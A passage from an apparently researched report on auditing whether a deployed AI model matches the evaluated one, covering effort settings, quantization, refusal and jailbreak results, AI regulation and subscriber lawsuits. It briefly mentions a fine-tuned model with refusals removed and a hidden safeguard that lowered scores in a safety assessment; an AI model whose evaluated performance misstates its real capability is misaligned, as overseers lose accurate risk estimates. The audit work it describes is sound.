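If several things changed, the strictest entry in each column applies. If the auditor knows that the answers differ but not why, the first row applies, because new weights are still a possible cause. A filter that passes requests to another model should be treated separately, because the other model has its own refusal rate.

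Even slight fine-tuning invalidates the old results, just as new weights do. When Pasquini and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the version closest to the original was one whose makers had removed its refusals.

New weights can also lower a score that the auditor might expect to rise. The journal version of the GPT-4 comparison by Chen and colleagues tested the model on composite numbers as well as primes. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 84.0% in March 2023 to 51.1% in June. Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March but did not raise it in June. This drop is better evidence of a lost ability than the all-prime test was, though the loss may be in how the model responded to the step-by-step prompt.

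Panin also cites a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt-model combinations lost accuracy after an API update. Even where overall accuracy rose, some predictions that had been right became wrong. An auditor who cares about particular tasks should therefore retest the model on those tasks, even if its average has improved.

### Why a ceiling carries over and a refusal rate does not

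Suppose the weights are unchanged and the evaluators had every option that users now have, plus some more. They could use high effort or low, with or without tools, and no filter stopped them. Let S be the set of strategies open to users, E the set open to the evaluators, and p(s) the probability that strategy s succeeds. If S is contained in E, then

$$\max_{s\in S}p(s)\le\max_{s\in E}p(s)$$

Users can't do better than the best strategy available to the evaluators. The published score is a good ceiling on users' results only if the evaluators came close to finding that strategy. For example, they should have tried several effort levels, because more reasoning doesn't help on every task. The argument doesn't strictly cover a quantized copy, because rounding changes the numbers used in the computation, but a large gain in ability from rounding would be surprising.

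A test of a weakened configuration can't establish an upper limit on what a stronger one can do, so scores lowered by Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been dangerous in a safety assessment. An upper limit also doesn't guarantee customers that level of performance, since a model that solves 80% of tasks at high effort may solve far fewer at low effort.

A refusal rate is an average over the answers that one configuration gives, so the inequality doesn't constrain it. With less time to reason, a model may miss that a request is harmful, and it may also refuse harmless requests that it would have understood with more thought. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

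A less capable configuration can even give more harmful help. Suppose Heron, the invented model, refuses 96% of harmful requests at high effort and gives a useful answer to 60% of the rest. At low effort it refuses 88% and gives a useful answer to 40% of the rest. The shares of harmful requests that get useful help are

$$0.04\times0.60=2.4\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.12\times0.40=4.8\%$$

Heron has become less capable, but a casual misuser is twice as likely to get help.

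### A change of effort, worked through

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Suppose Heron's developer does the same in its app on 1 September and announces it in the release notes. The developer's published results were all obtained at high effort: Heron answered 400 of 500 exam questions correctly, completed 12 of 20 attack tasks without filters, and had a refusal rate of 96%, and outside testers reportedly found no reliable jailbreak in the finished product.

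The auditor tests the app and, for comparison, the pinned snapshot on the API at both effort levels. These figures exclude refusals by filters.

| Test | API, high effort | API, medium effort | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions solved, of 500 | 401 | 368 | 365 |
| Harmful prompts refused, of 2,000 | 1,920 | 1,852 | 1,850 |

The API reproduces the published exam score at high effort and closely matches the app at medium effort. These results and the release notes make the effort setting a good explanation for the gap.

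The auditor had chosen a margin of two points for refusals before the test. The API at high effort refused 110 prompts that the app did not, and the app refused 40 that the API did not. The app therefore refused 70 fewer of the 2,000 prompts, a drop of 3.5 points with a standard error of 0.61. The 90% interval, from 2.5 to 4.5 points, lies entirely beyond the margin.

The attack-task result still serves as an upper estimate, though a rough one. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval around 60% runs from 36% to 81%. The jailbreak result depended on the model's refusals as well as the filters, and the refusals have weakened, so the auditor can't carry it over. The finding could read:

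> In tests from 1 to 14 October 2026, the Heron app behaved like the pinned Heron snapshot at medium reasoning effort, but the developer obtained its published results at high effort. The tests gave no sign of different weights but could have missed a small change. The app solved 73% of the exam questions, compared with the published 80%. The published result on attack tasks remains a rough upper estimate for the app. The app refused 92.5% of the test prompts, so the published refusal rate of 96% does not apply to it. Nobody has repeated the jailbreak tests at medium effort, so the published jailbreak result should not be used for the app.

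### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including how they tested a model and what they found. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself and request access to it through an API or its source code. The Commission could therefore compare the served model with the evaluated one, but the Act doesn't require the developer to show that they match.

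The safety chapter of the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers who sign the voluntary code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, describing the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ. They must update the report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The chapter's examples include further training, new tools and more computation when answering. A developer that makes such a change on purpose must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

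Under the chapter, signatories also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These evaluators could do much of the work described in earlier sections. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, and the chapter does not require a weight hash or an attestation. A 4-bit copy that refused far fewer harmful requests should count as a material change, but a provider that never tested the copy might not know that refusals had dropped.

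California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Their safety frameworks explain how they decide that a modification is substantial, so the threshold can differ between companies. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break that rule by knowingly publishing reassuring results for one model and serving a more dangerous one, but the law doesn't routinely require developers to prove that the model they serve is the one they evaluated.

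New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same gap as California's law. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, with published frameworks and reports tied to new or substantially modified models.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit could verify the served model's identity only if its scope included the public endpoint. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures could work entirely from documents, without querying the served model. To verify the model's identity, the auditor would need to check a sample of logged production requests against the evaluated weights.

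### Developers' own triggers for new tests

The large developers also set their own rules for when to test again. They revise these rules often, so an auditor should save the version in force on the day of the change.

| Framework | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular risk reports, every three to six months, with further discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model |
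| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model, or a significant change in how it deploys an existing one that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

All three companies used to have numerical triggers. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that also counts better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Outsiders could have checked these triggers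 more easily than a phrase like "material increase" if the companies had published the figures. But compute is a poor way to judge a change to a system prompt or filter, because such changes use almost none.

The triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based mainly on greater capability. That suits the danger these frameworks address, but a quantized copy with the same scores and weaker refusals could fail to set them off. OpenAI's wording about deployment best fits this report's question because it concerns whether the old reports still apply, though OpenAI decides what counts as significant.

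### What contracts promise

The large developers' consumer terms of service generally let the company change features, and they exclude most guarantees about quality. The promise to keep a snapshot fixed usually appears in technical documentation, so a customer who wants to enforce it should check whether the contract makes that documentation binding.

Statements of intent are weaker still. In its 2025 account of three infrastructure faults, Anthropic wrote that it has "strict equivalence standards" for the different kinds of processor that run Claude, and aims to give users the same quality on each. This describes an engineering goal, but not how large a difference Anthropic would accept or what customers would receive if the difference exceeded that limit.

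Panin, whose company sells hardware for running models locally, advises businesses to demand notice before a provider changes reasoning effort or routing. A useful contract clause would name the model's identifier and require notice of changes to weights, precision, default effort, system prompts, filters and fallback models. It would also give the customer time to run the old and new versions side by side. Someone paying $20 a month can't negotiate such a clause, though large customers may be able to.

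### Claude subscribers in court

By 14 April 2026, complaints about Claude's performance had become widespread (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Lawsuits followed and were consolidated into *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, No. 3:26-cv-07699-RFL, a consumer class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Panin, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid Pro and Max plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026. Anthropic was still defending the case in mid-November.

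Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes subscriber Isabelo Pascual's complaint, which covers the same dates and is probably part of that case. Pascual alleges that Claude Code reasoned less well, lost context and repeated tasks, which used up customers' allowances. He also objects to a rule introduced on 26 March that made customers reach their five-hour limits sooner at busy times. Anthropic reset the limits and dropped the rule on 6 May, but according to the complaint it refunded nobody for the earlier period.

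Anthropic's April account of the three changes to Claude Code supports some of the background facts but not the claim of wrongdoing. Panin calls all three changes intentional, but the loss of earlier reasoning was a bug. Anthropic had also told users about the lower default effort and let them reverse it.

None of this is an allegation that Anthropic secretly served different weights. The last of the three changes ended on 20 April, so the final 16 days of the alleged period seem to concern usage limits more than the quality of answers. A subscriber who had saved answers in February and repeated the same tasks in March could show how much worse the product became. Without those saved answers, it would be hard to separate the effect of each change or put a price on it.

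Other suits concern only how much customers may use Claude, or combine that complaint with one about quality. In July, *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reported one that makes both complaints. The suit furthest along is *Kahn v. Anthropic*, No. 3:26-cv-05763-AGT, over the advertising of Max plans as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Those multiples apply to each five-hour session. According to the court order (Justia, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*), the plaintiffs calculated that the weekly allowance for one model was only 3.5 or 6 times Pro's.

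NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that on 6 November the judge let claims of deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract proceed, and dismissed others but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Anthropic had argued that reasonable customers would take the multiples to apply to a session and that its website disclosed the limits. The judge found the disclosures too far removed from the main sales pages to end the case at this stage. He has not decided whether customers were misled, because a court ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true.

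The ruling isn't about model identity, but a customer might try similar reasoning against a company that advertised a benchmark score prominently and mentioned the special configuration only on a distant page. Business customers might have to rely on other claims, because the judge dismissed Kahn's own claim under California's consumer law for not giving enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal purposes.

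### How strongly to word the conclusion

A report should make the strongest claim that its evidence supports and no stronger. When the auditor finds no mismatch, there are four grades.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| No difference detected at this power | A comparison test that did not flag the endpoint, with its measured power | "The test found no difference between Heron's endpoint and the reference. It would have caught a 4-bit copy about 90% of the time, but an 8-bit copy only 30%." |
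| Equivalent within a margin | An interval that lies wholly inside a margin chosen beforehand | "On these 5,000 prompts, the endpoint's refusal rate was within two points of the reference's." |
| Matches the evaluated weights on inspected requests | Logged requests replayed on weights with the recorded hash | "All 300 sampled answers matched the evaluated weights under the logged settings. The company supplied the logs." |
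| Identity attested | A valid hardware attestation linking the answers to the evaluated hash and reviewed software | "The hardware attested that weights with the evaluated hash produced these answers. This does not cover requests sent outside the protected environment." |

The higher grades can be expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts a baseline audit of a frontier developer at $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level at more than $1 million, according to Panin, though those audits cover much more than model identity. A comparison of text answers can cost less than a dollar, so an auditor with a small budget can still publish a useful result at the first grade if the report states the test's power.

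Findings of a mismatch need the same care. If a comparison test has failed twice on new answers, the report can say "The endpoint's answers differ from the reference's, and the cause is unknown." "The endpoint runs the evaluated model at lower effort" requires a match under that setting and, ideally, confirmation from the provider. "The answers are consistent with Egret and not with any tested configuration of Heron" requires two different kinds of fingerprint and a direct comparison with Egret. "The provider substituted Egret for Heron" requires logs, an admission or similar evidence from inside the company. Calling the substitution deliberate also requires evidence of intent, because a routing fault could produce the same answers.
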